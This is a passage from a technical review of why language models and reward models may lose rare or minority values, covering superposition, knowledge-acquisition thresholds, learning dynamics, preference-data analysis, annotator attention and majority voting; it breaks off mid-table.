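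A value that matters only in rare conversations could therefore share a direction with something unrelated and still work nearly every time. The network would still represent the value, though less distinctly, and would mostly make errors when both came up in the same conversation.

But both analyses mostly assume that all features are equally rare, which doesn't describe a rare value among common ones. Elhage and colleagues also started with five equally important features in two dimensions, each present in 5% of inputs, and then made one rarer. The five vectors initially formed a regular pentagon. As the one feature became rarer, the other vectors moved into its space. Past a certain point, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite vectors, and the rarest feature had no vector.

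So a feature benefits when the other features are rare too, but is at a disadvantage when it is the rarest. The formula of Scherlis and colleagues also fixes every feature's variance at 1, so a rarer feature is stronger whenever it appears. A value that is rare and no stronger than the others when it comes up would also lose importance.

### Features in open language models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, asked whether large language models ignore rare features or let them overlap. They first showed that small networks can do either on the same data, depending on weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights toward zero. They trained networks with 10 to 100 dimensions on 1,000 features of unequal frequency. With strong weight decay, the networks represented little more than the most frequent features, and the loss closely matched the total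 frequency of the features they ignored. With weak weight decay, or with the setting reversed to push vectors toward a fixed length, the networks represented nearly all features as vectors, and the loss came from overlaps between those vectors.

This matters for the hypothesis because a different choice about the optimizer was enough to make the network blur what it had previously dropped, even though its capacity and data were unchanged.

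Liu and colleagues then examined four open model families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and studied the matrix that turns a model's last internal vector into a score for every next token. A typical vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens, while the internal vector has at most a few thousand dimensions. The average squared overlap between token vectors fell roughly in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions, as it should if many vectors spread out almost evenly. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell with an exponent of 0.91, close to the exponent of 1 in their small networks when all features overlapped. They concluded that language models operate in what they call strong superposition.

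That is evidence against a simple threshold, but not for uniform degradation. In the small networks with strong superposition, frequent features had longer vectors with little overlap, while rare features had shorter vectors with more. The networks kept every feature but represented the rare ones least clearly. Space was less scarce than the number of dimensions suggests, since about $m^2/2$ features could have small overlaps in $m$ dimensions. For an internal vector with 4,096 dimensions, that would be about 8 million features.

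Rare tokens may be unusually likely to keep a vector. A language model's loss rises whenever it gives a high score to the wrong token, so even a very rare token needs a vector that keeps its score low in most contexts. Liu and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why language models superpose so strongly. A rarely relevant value need not create the same pressure, because a model that has no vector for it makes no errors in the conversations where it doesn't matter.

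### Rare facts in web text

The clearest evidence for a threshold in language models comes from Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Each time a biography appeared in training, its sentences were in a new order, with randomly chosen wording. They trained Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on a mix of these biographies and ordinary web text. A model counted as remembering a fact only if it completed a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with exactly the right words.

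A 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies in the mix, gave these results, averaged over three runs:

| Biographies' share of training text | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Doubling the biographies' share of the training data from 10% to 20% did not improve recall, but doubling it again to 40% raised recall a hundredfold. In a 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies, recall stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and reached 80% at a share of 40%. With the share held fixed, recall was also near zero in the smallest models and rose quickly to more than 60% above a critical model size. This critical size was smaller when the biographies' share was larger. The 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models, which were tested in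 shorter runs with fewer biographies, also had a critical share.

Exact-match scoring can make gradual learning look sudden because it gives no credit for nearly correct answers. But Gu and colleagues found the same transitions in the validation loss, a continuous measure of error that reflects partial progress.

Further experiments tested whether the small models just needed more training. At a share of 20%, the 70-million-parameter model's recall stayed near zero even after training 16 times as long, on 512 billion tokens, with about 3,000 exposures to each biography. The 410-million-parameter model's recall also stayed near zero after about 200 exposures per biography. At larger shares, halving the share roughly doubled the training needed to reach a given accuracy. Below 40%, the requirement grew much faster, and at 25% it was more than 2.9 times what a power law fitted to the larger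 shares predicted.

Gu and colleagues explain these results by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack, who takes whatever has the most value for its weight. Here the value is the reduction in loss, and the weight is the number of bits. Each bit spent on a fact lowers the average loss by the fact's frequency $f$ in the training text. Bits spent on web text have diminishing returns, because the loss on web text falls as a power law, $A M^{-\alpha}$, in the model's capacity $M$. The best use of a small capacity is therefore to spend all of it on web text. Facts become worth storing only when the next bit of web text would lower the loss by less than $f$, which gives a threshold frequency of

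$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

The marginal value of web text acts as the threshold. Recall rose so sharply in the main experiments because all the biographies were equally frequent and therefore passed the threshold together.

Gu and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at 0.283 from the loss on web text, so the formula predicts that the threshold should fall as model size grows, with an exponent of 1.283. To test this, they divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups of different frequencies and recorded how rare a group could be before recall fell below 80%. The measured exponent was 1.152, which means that a model ten times as large can learn facts that are roughly 14 times as rare.

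The pattern also appeared in other developers' models. Gu and colleagues tested the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often each fact appears in training text. Larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects, and the popularity threshold roughly followed a power law in model size, with a slope that differed between families.

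The numerical thresholds for biographies can't be applied to values, because values differ from facts in ways that affect the threshold. An invented person's birth city is arbitrary, so nothing else in the data helps to predict it. A value is more like a rule that applies to many prompts, and it may build on concepts the model has already learned. In the 20% mixture, each biography made up about one part in 1.6 million of the training text. A norm that matters in one conversation in a hundred is thousands of times more frequent, although it probably takes more bits to store than a birth city.

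In another experiment, Gu and colleagues replaced the documents that mentioned slopes in a mathematics dataset with worked examples of calculating the slope between two points. The coordinates were random, so a model had to learn the procedure to do well on new questions. Accuracy again stayed low and then rose sharply, both as the model grew and as the dataset's share of the training data increased. This suggests that a threshold can apply to a skill as well as to a memorized fact, though a slope question has one correct answer and a question about values often doesn't.

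Gu and colleagues also point out that real datasets mix items of different difficulty, which may have different thresholds. If values vary in the same way, a small model could drop them one after another while its average accuracy declined smoothly. An experimenter who reported only the average would wrongly conclude that all the values had degraded equally.

### How close models come to optimal compression

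The knapsack account assumes that a fully trained model uses its capacity optimally. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea by measuring how efficiently language models compress text. They estimated how much information a model's internal vectors carry about the preceding text and about the text that follows, then divided the second quantity by the first. This score approaches 1 as a model nears the information bottleneck bound.

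They followed OLMo2 7B, an open model with published checkpoints, through pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Its vectors first gained information about the following text. Then, as the loss levelled off, the vectors slowly lost information about the input and moved toward the bound. The 32-billion-parameter version did the same. The 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the bound. Three SmolLM2 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters also failed to get close to it.

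The size at which compression becomes difficult seems to depend on how much a model has to learn. Pythia 1.4B compressed better than OLMo2 1B, and Conklin and colleagues suggest this is because Pythia was trained on only 7.5% as many tokens. Pythia 6.9B, trained on the same data as Pythia 1.4B, was still adding information late in training, so its training appears to have stopped too soon.

These results show that models compress, but they are weak evidence for or against a threshold, because the ratio measures only the total amount of information, not how a model divides it. Conklin and colleagues also measure how far models are from a simple limit, at which every bit a model keeps about the input is also a bit about the output. The true information bottleneck bound can be stricter.

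They also used 10,000 examples from Tulu, a public collection of training data, to estimate how much information a model's internal vectors contain about whether raters preferred or rejected a response. Across 47 models, this quantity had a correlation of 0.76 with average performance on six benchmarks, compared with 0.52 for compression efficiency. For following instructions, preference information predicted performance (0.39), while compression efficiency hardly did (0.07).

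The measurement can't show which preferences survive, because each response is labeled only as preferred or rejected, without the reason for the choice. Conklin and colleagues note that the preferred responses in Tulu are often the more relevant or more correct ones. A model could therefore score high by separating right answers from wrong ones, even if it has kept nothing about brevity, tact or minority views. Their method accepts other labels, so an experimenter could estimate the information about each value separately and compare small models with large ones.

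Preference information can also change after pretraining. Llama models further trained on instructions and preferences consistently had more of it than Llama models that weren't. The same was true of Gemma 3, but earlier Gemma models had no clear pattern. Conklin's companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, describes this later training as changing what counts as distortion. Information that helps a model continue web text may become dispensable once the goal is to produce responses people like. A value's place in the order would then depend on the stage of training as well as the size of the model.

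### When training stops too early

A network can also lack a weak component because training ended before learning it, and the result can look exactly like a capacity limit. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived the order of learning in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity. They split the correlation between inputs and outputs into independent modes, each with a strength $s$. If a mode starts at a small value $u_0$, the network's version of it at time $t$ is

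$$u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/u_0}$$

where $\tau$ is larger when the learning rate is smaller. The curve is S-shaped. A mode stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly toward $s$, and the wait is roughly proportional to $1/s$.

If a network learns two modes with strengths of 1 and 0.2, both starting at 0.001, then at $t = 7\tau$ it has learned more than 99% of the strong mode and about 8% of the weak one. By $t = 20\tau$ it has learned 94% of the weak one. The network has room for both modes but needs about three times as long to learn the weak one, so someone who stopped at $7\tau$ might wrongly conclude that it lacked capacity.

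The same theory includes a true capacity limit. If the hidden layer has $N$ units and there are more than $N$ modes, the network learns only the $N$ strongest by the end of training. A fully trained narrow network can therefore compute almost the same function as a wide network partway through training. Saxe and colleagues found that a nonlinear network learned in a similar order in simulations, though they expect this to depend on the task.

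Language models also learn facts in a partly predictable order. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports that statistics on short word sequences, computed before training began, predicted when models of three sizes would learn new facts, typically to within a factor of two. Frequency wasn't the only influence, because in an artificial language, otherwise identical facts took longer to learn when the evidence for them appeared only in longer sequences. By the same reasoning, a model might learn a preference for polite words before an objection to subtle manipulation, even if both decided the same number of comparisons.

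A plateau does not reliably rule out short training as the reason a model has failed to learn something. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) found that accuracy on rarer facts levelled off relatively early, which suggests that more training alone would not have taught the models those facts. But an S-shaped learning curve is also flat before it rises. If a weak component has stayed flat for a long time, the model may be unable to learn it, or may still learn it later.

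### When there are too few examples

Some components are too faint to find in the available data, however large the network is and however long it trains. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, studied a dataset of $M$ samples with $N$ measurements each. All directions in the data contain noise with a variance of 1, and a few have some extra variance from a real signal. The largest variance found in the sample stands out from the noise only if the true variance in some direction exceeds

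$$1 + \sqrt{\frac{N}{M}}$$

Below this threshold, the largest variance in a large sample approaches the value it would have with no signal. Baik and colleagues proved this for complex-valued Gaussian data with at least as many samples as measurements, and conjectured that the same threshold holds for real-valued data.

Smaller groups need disproportionately more data to cross the threshold. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 measurements per sample, and an unlabeled minority of 10% differs from everyone else by one noise standard deviation along some direction. The difference adds $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ to the variance in that direction, so if the threshold applies to such a population, detecting the difference takes about 123,000 samples. A minority of 1% adds only 0.0099 and needs about 10 million samples, more than 80 times as many.

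In *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, Lampinen and Ganguli (2018) found a similar threshold in deep linear networks. They trained a student network on the noisy outputs of a teacher network. When a mode of the teacher was too weak relative to the noise, the strongest patterns in the training data had no overlap with it, and the student learned noise instead. The lowest test error a student could reach by stopping training at the right time depended mainly on the task and the noise. A larger student did no better if the smaller one could already fit the training data.

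### Telling the three causes apart

To separate the three explanations, an experimenter can measure what share of the weak component a model recovers on new data, testing several model sizes, training lengths and amounts of data. The experimenter varies one of these at a time to see which change brings the component back. Total loss reveals little about the cause because a weak component contributes so little to it.

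| Change | Too little capacity | Too little training | Too few examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train longer on the same examples | Still missing | Recovered | Still missing |
| Use a larger model, trained until recovery stops improving | Recovered | No further gain | Still missing |
| Add new examples in the same proportions, again training fully | Still missing | No further gain | Recovered |

Comparing model sizes is informative only once longer training has stopped helping at each size. Larger models tend to memorize faster, so a larger model trained for the same number of steps might learn a component that the smaller one would also have learned with more training. More than one limit can also apply at once, and then no single change restores the component.

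In a single pass through the data, the number of examples equals the number of training steps multiplied by the batch size, so data and training time increase together. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that what looks like a shortage of data in pretraining may therefore really be a shortage of steps. Reward models usually train for one pass, so their results are especially easy to misread in this way. The two can be separated by repeating examples, which adds steps without new data, or by using a larger batch, which adds data without more steps. The shape of the curves may also help show what limits performance, because in the solvable model in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), performance improves at different rates with model size and with training time.

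By these tests, the biography results point to capacity. At a 20% share, 16 times as much training did not help the 70-million-parameter model, and 3,000 exposures are plenty for learning a birth city. Larger models did learn the facts from the same mixture. The rival explanation is that a small model learns a fact but loses it while training on web text, before the fact appears again. Earlier work that Gu and colleagues cite proposed a frequency threshold for this reason. The two explanations are hard to separate by changing model size, because larger models also forget more slowly.

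## Which values are weakly expressed, and what is lost before training starts?

Unless someone has measured how strong each value's signal is, a threshold can't predict which values a model will lose. Researchers have measured signal strength only indirectly, by counting how often values come up in preference data and by splitting such data into statistical components.

### How often each value comes up

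*Value Imprint* sorts human values into seven categories, based on a search for papers on the subject in nine journals, mostly in philosophy. Five annotators assigned one category to each of 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations from Anthropic. They agreed closely in a trial where all five labeled the same 200 texts. RoBERTa, a small language model, was trained on the labels and then classified all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets: WebGPT Comparisons, from OpenAI, which contains questions with researched answers, and Alpaca GPT-4, which contains instructions with answers by GPT-4. People checked 500 of the classifications and found 84% correct.

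| Dataset | Wisdom or knowledge | Information seeking | Justice and human or animal rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 78.17% | 5.67% | 0.04% |
| Alpaca GPT-4 | 66.56% | 26.45% | 0.17% |
| HH-RLHF (preferred responses) | 33.84% | 31.71% | 1.76% |

In WebGPT, 0.04% is about 8 texts out of 19,578, too few for a classifier with a 16% error rate to count reliably. The annotators also labeled 3.12% of their HH-RLHF sample as justice and rights, nearly double the classifier's figure. Errors of this size can change the order of the two largest categories in HH-RLHF, because the annotators' labels put information seeking (37%) ahead of wisdom or knowledge (31%). But justice and rights came last in the annotators' sample and in the classifier's results for all three datasets.

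These shares measure how often a conversation touches on a value, which is only part of signal strength. In HH-RLHF, justice and rights have the same 1.76% share in the rejected responses as in the preferred ones. This is to be expected, since both versions of a conversation are identical up to the last reply, and the classifier was given at most 128 tokens of each text, or roughly 100 words. The audit therefore can't show how often concern for justice decided which reply people preferred.

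The classifier's scores are also a small test of whether models learn rare categories poorly. Justice and rights was the rarest category in the training labels, yet the classifier recognized it best, with an F1 score of 0.88 (a perfect score is 1). It did worst on empathy (0.63) and well-being (0.65), which were about twice as common. The researchers had strengthened the training signal for rare categories by weighting errors on them more heavily in the loss and showing the model rare examples more often. Texts about slavery or beating a dog probably also contain more distinctive words than texts about well-being.

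### What the smaller components contain

Principal component analysis takes a set of vectors and finds the directions along which they vary most. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied it to 550,000 comparisons. For each comparison, they subtracted a reward model's internal vector for the rejected response from its vector for the preferred one. They then found the principal components of these differences. Each component can serve as a simple reward model that scores a response by how far the response's vector points in that direction.

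With vectors from a 2-billion-parameter reward model, the first component alone picked the better response in 73.5% of cases on RewardBench, a standard test. A scoring layer trained on all the comparisons in the usual way was right in 73.3%. The other components seemed to add nothing on average, but some of the smaller ones were far more accurate than the trained layer on narrow tests. The best component for humor was right 96% of the time, compared with 69% for the trained layer. The figures were 80% and 51% for user-friendliness, and 83% and 66% for storytelling.

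Some of this advantage is luck, because Luo and colleagues tried 100 scoring directions and reported the best on each test. The narrow tests had as few as 80 or so examples, so the best of 100 useless directions would score about 64%, but luck can't explain 96%. In another experiment, they used just five example comparisons of each kind to weight each component, and average accuracy on the narrow tests rose from 71% to 90%. Even random directions weighted the same way reached 85%. The internal vectors therefore still contained the weaker preferences, but the usual single score left them out.

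Luo and colleagues report accuracy instead of each component's share of the variance, so their results don't show where a water level would fall. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) finds that a relatively small set of preferences accounts for much of the variation between people. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes preferences over chatbot responses with 15 named dimensions, including conciseness, structure and emotional resonance. The paper notes that no set of 15 directions can capture more variance than the first 15 principal components.

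There are two reasons to be careful about the strength of the first component. The vectors came from an existing reward model, whose earlier training had probably stretched them along whatever direction best predicted choices. The theoretical argument for linking principal components to preferences also fails. It assumes that the difference vectors average zero, which removes the systematic difference between preferred and rejected responses that a reward model learns from. The unspecified constant in the derivation's final equation is −1/4, and with a negative constant the only solution is a reward model that scores everything zero.

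The reward model's vectors had 2,048 dimensions, and accuracy stopped improving after about 100 scoring directions. Luo and colleagues did not examine whether the smallest components contain noise or meaningful subtleties. A preference that one annotator in a hundred holds would probably be among them.

### When the candidate answers are alike

Comparing responses can reveal a preference only if the responses differ on what that preference is about. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model that writes the replies produces only secular ones, nobody's choice between them will show which kind they prefer.

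*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using two dimensions that Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One dimension runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression.

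The polling company YouGov recruited representative samples totaling 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked a favorite from four responses to each. Two responses expressed opposite ends of a dimension, one was balanced, and one was a language model's default answer. In every country, people's preferences centered on the balanced response but varied widely, and a substantial number of people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values.

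Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models' average positions were secular and self-expressive, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. The models leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some shifted toward traditional and survival values in Hindi.

Developers usually create the candidate answers for a comparison by sampling several from a model. On average across the models, a set of four sampled answers included a traditional one 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Making the sampling more random did not reliably raise these rates.

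To see how this affects learning, the team took the prompts from PRISM, a preference dataset with unusually diverse annotators, and told GPT-4o to choose responses that favored a single value, such as traditional values, in every comparison. They then fine-tuned Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on its choices. With ordinary candidate responses, even from 21 different models, the tuned models expressed the value better than the originals only about half the time, no better than chance.

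Next, they used as candidates four answers that one model wrote at once to "represent diverse values". The fine-tuned models now beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The learners' capacity and the judge's rule hadn't changed, so capacity can't explain the earlier failure. The judge had compared answers only on the chosen value, but that value gave almost no signal because the earlier candidates hardly varied in it.

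### Are values learnable because they have few dimensions?

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI systems can learn human values only because those values have few dimensions. In this account, evolution compressed human motivation into a small number of low-bandwidth channels, so an observer needs to infer only what passes through them to predict human behavior. The post uses a formula by Abbeel and Ng for how many demonstrations a learner needs to infer an expert's goals. The formula gives at least 20 billion demonstrations for high-dimensional values and about 200 times fewer for low-dimensional ones. The author is confident in the direction of this result but not in the numbers.

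*Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) proves a similar result for comparisons. Its model scores a response with a matrix that combines facts about the user with features of the response. If 100 numbers describe the user and 4,096 describe the response, the matrix has 409,600 entries. Suppose the matrix has rank 5, so only five combinations of user traits affect preferences. The learner then has to estimate about 21,000 numbers, and the theorem guarantees the same accuracy with about one-twentieth as many comparisons.

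However, Lee and colleagues assume the low rank and don't derive it from data. This assumption makes values easier to learn, but it also makes the learner drop weak ones. If people differed in a sixth way, a learner limited to rank 5 would have to leave something out, usually the weakest combination of the six, and more data would not help.

The LessWrong post cites the component analysis by Luo and colleagues as evidence that preferences have few dimensions. But the analysis can find only the dimensions along which the candidate responses varied, and language models wrote most of those responses. Suppose people care equally about length and religious tone. If almost every pair of responses differs in length but only one pair in fifty differs in religious tone, religious tone will have about a fiftieth as much variance as length, so it will look like a minor component or noise.

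Human values may still have few dimensions despite this objection. Inglehart and Welzel found two main ones by surveying people directly, so no language model had narrowed the options, though the survey's designers had chosen the questions. But Zhang and colleagues found that sampled responses hardly vary along these two dimensions. Preference data could therefore correctly show that values have few dimensions but still contain the wrong ones.

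A value represented in few dimensions can still take many bits to store. One direction in a model's internal vector may separate kind answers from cruel ones, but only because the rest of the network already computes what counts as cruel, and storing that knowledge may take a great deal of capacity.

### The judge as a channel

Even when the candidates differ in the right ways, the dataset records only what the judge manages to express. Cao models this in two stages. What a person wants, $U$, becomes an internal judgment, $H$, which the person expresses as feedback, $Y$. Each stage can carry only a limited amount of information, so the feedback can't carry more bits about $U$ than the narrower stage allows. This limit is the channel's capacity, $C$.

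Suppose a person could want any of $M$ things with equal probability, each of which calls for a different response. Identifying one of them takes $\log_2 M$ bits. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how often anyone can identify the right one with fewer bits. If every wrong response counts as one error, the average error is at least

$$1 - \frac{C + 1}{\log_2 M}$$

With 1,024 possible targets and a capacity of 4 bits, at least $1 - 5/10$, or half, of the responses will be wrong. With about a million targets and the same capacity, at least 75% will be wrong. To reduce the error on 1,024 targets to 10%, the judge would have to convey at least 8 bits.

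The formula has no term for the size of the dataset, and Cao concludes that more labels alone can't lower the floor. This conclusion depends on the assumption that each piece of feedback concerns a new target. If the same values lay behind many of a person's judgments, and each judgment revealed something new about them, the bits would add up and the floor would fall. The result fits best where judges repeat the same omission, for example when none of them checks a response for bias.

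The floor also doesn't show which values are lost. A judge who reports the right target half the time and a random wrong one otherwise needs almost exactly 4 bits, and errors are equally likely for every target. A judge who always recognizes 367 of the 1,024 targets and answers "something else" for the rest also needs about 4 bits. A learner relying on this second judge gets the 367 targets right every time and almost never gets the others right, so the overall error is 64%, compared with 50% for the first judge.

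In this example, blurring is better than dropping because all the targets are equally likely and equally bad to miss. Reverse water-filling drops components because their signal strengths differ, and Cao's theorem doesn't include such differences. Cao also leaves measuring the capacity of real annotators to future work.

### Differences that judges overlook

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, explains why some values may pass through a judge much more weakly than others. Let $\Delta$ be how much better response A is than response B in the judge's own view after careful thought. Xing models the actual choice as

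$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \eta + \beta\Delta$$

Here $\beta$ is the attention the judge gives to the difference, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as favoring the first response or a familiar format. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case with no default tendency and the same attention in every comparison.

Suppose A is better by $\Delta = 2.2$ and there is no default tendency. With full attention ($\beta = 1$), the judge picks A 90% of the time. If the advantage is hard to spot and $\beta$ is only 0.1, the judge picks A about 55% of the time. A fully attentive judge would also pick A about 55% of the time if $\Delta$ were only 0.22. Xing calls the overlooked difference "hard because hidden" and the small one "hard because close". A reward model gives both the same score gap, so it scores a serious difference that people rarely notice as if they were nearly indifferent.

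Learning hidden differences also takes many more labels. Suppose a learner knows that two responses differ by 2.2 and wants to find out which is better, with at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's bound, one label might be enough at full attention, but it takes at least 68 at a tenth of full attention and at least about 6,700 at a hundredth. At zero attention, no number of labels is enough.

Attention affects the order in which a capacity-limited learner would lose values. Signal strength depends on the square of the score gap, so a value that gets a tenth of the attention leaves about a hundredth of the signal. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, an obvious spelling error and dangerous medical advice produced the same score gap because people noticed both. If the medical error took effort to detect, the spelling error would produce the larger gap, and an optimal compressor would keep the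 concern for spelling longer.

Xing proves that choice frequencies alone don't contain enough information for any statistical method to correct for attention. For any scores assigned to the responses, however wrong, some combination of attention and default tendencies produces exactly the observed choices.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. People pick A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but the difference between B and C is easier to see, so they pick B over C 88% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons gives B the highest score. Because each option gets a single score across all its comparisons, B's large margin over C raises its score above A's.

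Xing looked for traces of this in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two language models' answers. If a single score per model explained the votes, then for any three models A, B and C, A's log-odds advantage over B plus B's over C would equal A's over C. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, 4.2% of the variation in log odds did not fit this pattern, while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

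The effect is real but small, and it is weak evidence for limited attention because, as Xing points out, combining votes from different people and prompts can also create such loops. But the estimated excess was largest for coding questions, where good judgment probably takes the most effort, which fits the attention account.

### Several judges, one label

Dataset builders often collect several judgments of each item and keep only the majority's. This is also a threshold, and it applies before any reward model averages the annotators' views. Suppose 10% of annotators hold some view. If three randomly chosen annotators vote on each item, it is the majority view 2.8% of the time. With nine annotators, that falls below 0.1%. Adding annotators per item therefore removes more of the view, whereas keeping the individual votes would preserve it at 10%.

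*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined how majority voting affects HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts. Three people labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Each two-to-one vote discards one of three judgments, so majority voting removed about one judgment in six.

In the test set, annotators disagreed on 68% of the posts that the majority called offensive but only 36% of those it called normal, so judgments were discarded more often for the offensive posts. On 42.6% of the disputed posts, annotators disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. Annotators who disagreed on these posts had often highlighted much the same words as the reason for their label, which suggests that they read the post in the same way but applied different thresholds.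 With only three annotators per post, though, some of the dissent may still be carelessness.

Muhumuza and colleagues trained one model on the majority labels, another on the split of votes, and a third with a separate output for each of 106 annotators. All three were right on at least 80% of the posts annotators agreed on but only 55% to 58% of the disputed ones. They conclude that no later step can recover what majority voting removes, so the fix has to come when people label the data.

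The experiment doesn't establish that much. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the majority label, so a model that correctly predicted a dissenter's judgment would be marked wrong. The model trained on vote splits also still had the minority votes in its data. The loss shows more clearly in how confident the models were when they got the hateful-or-offensive posts wrong. The model trained on majority labels, which hid the fact that people disagreed, had an average confidence of 71% in these errors, compared with 65% for the model trained on vote splits and 50% for the one with separate outputs.

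In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied answers that more than one group might accept. For example, the usual answer to when Malaysia became independent is 1957, when Malaya gained independence, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah and Sarawak joined. Twenty Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 prompts on local topics. Each prompt had three responses and was judged by three people, who could accept any number of them. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses. Keeping only the most accepted response to each prompt would have discarded 54% of all acceptances.

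The 79% figure mostly shows that people found the responses tolerable, and it gives little evidence about whether different groups favored different answers. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If every rating had been an independent random draw with that probability, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more majority-accepted responses. Chua and colleagues also did not train a reward model, which would score every response instead of keeping a single winner.

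Their study does point to a limit of ordinary comparisons, which show only which of two responses is better, not whether either is acceptable. Two answers that everyone finds acceptable can produce the same even split as two answers that everyone rejects.

### What a larger model cannot restore

Let $V$ be a value, $L$ the labels together with the responses they refer to, and $W$ the weights of a model trained on them. If the model learns about $V$ only through $L$, then the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, gives

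$$I(V;W) \le I(V;L)$$

This formula doesn't include model size. If the candidates never varied in a value, or majority voting removed every judgment that reflected it, $I(V;L)$ is zero, and even a larger model trained only on those labels will learn nothing about that value.

Language models usually learn things in pretraining that their preference labels don't contain. The model that Zhang and colleagues prompted for diverse answers could write traditional ones because it had already learned about traditional values, but the labels didn't show that some people prefer such answers.

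If judges usually overlook a value but occasionally notice it, and their default tendencies don't hide it, the labels still contain a faint trace of it. A large model with enough labels could learn the value from that trace, but in a small model it would have to compete for capacity with everything the judges noticed easily.

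## Do reward models and preference training drop minority preferences?

A minority's preferences can be present in the labels and still have no effect on the trained model. Developers can lose them when fitting the reward model, or later when training the language model to score higher on it. Most of the published evidence concerns losses that would also occur in a model of unlimited capacity, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears that limited capacity causes models to drop minority preferences.

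### Why one reward model fits the average

Suppose group $u$ makes up a share $\eta_u$ of the annotators and picks response A over response B with probability $p_u$. The reward model has no information about which group made a choice. In the pooled data, A wins with probability

$$p = \sum_u \eta_u\, p_u$$

This is the average that a single reward model fits in the proof by Chakraborty and colleagues. Their lower bound on each group's error starts from the distance between the average and the group. With two groups, the average differs from group $u$'s own preferences by $1-\eta_u$ times the difference between the groups. A small change in the reward model's parameters can change its predicted choices only by a limited amount. The parameters that fit the average, $\phi^*$, must therefore lie some distance from the parameters that would fit the group, $\phi_u^*$:

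$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

For two groups, $\epsilon$ is the total variation distance between their preferences, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. $D$ is the maximum length of the feature vector from which the model computes a score, and it appears in the bound because longer vectors need smaller parameters to produce the same scores. The bound is nine times as high for a group with 10% of the annotators as for one with 90%. A second bound shows that a language model trained on these scores falls short of the best model for the group. The shortfall grows with the same factor, $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$, and as the penalty for drifting from the starting model weakens.

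The bounds guarantee an error, but they don't imply that the group's preference disappears. In the earlier film review example, pooling cuts the minority's score gap for brevity from 2.2 to 0.32. A reward model that learns 0.32 still ranks the shorter review first.

A larger reward model would not necessarily be able to identify the groups. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify hidden types of annotators. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would in a population that chose at random. If nobody records which choices came from the same person, the two populations produce identical data. Rankings of all three responses would tell them apart, because B would always come second in the divided population.

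### Opposed groups and compatible groups

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the averaging problem on two groups of users with conflicting preferences, simulated by GPT-4. They varied the size of each group and trained a single reward model on the mixture. The last column below is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by group size.

| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Accuracy weighted by group size |
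|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 69% |
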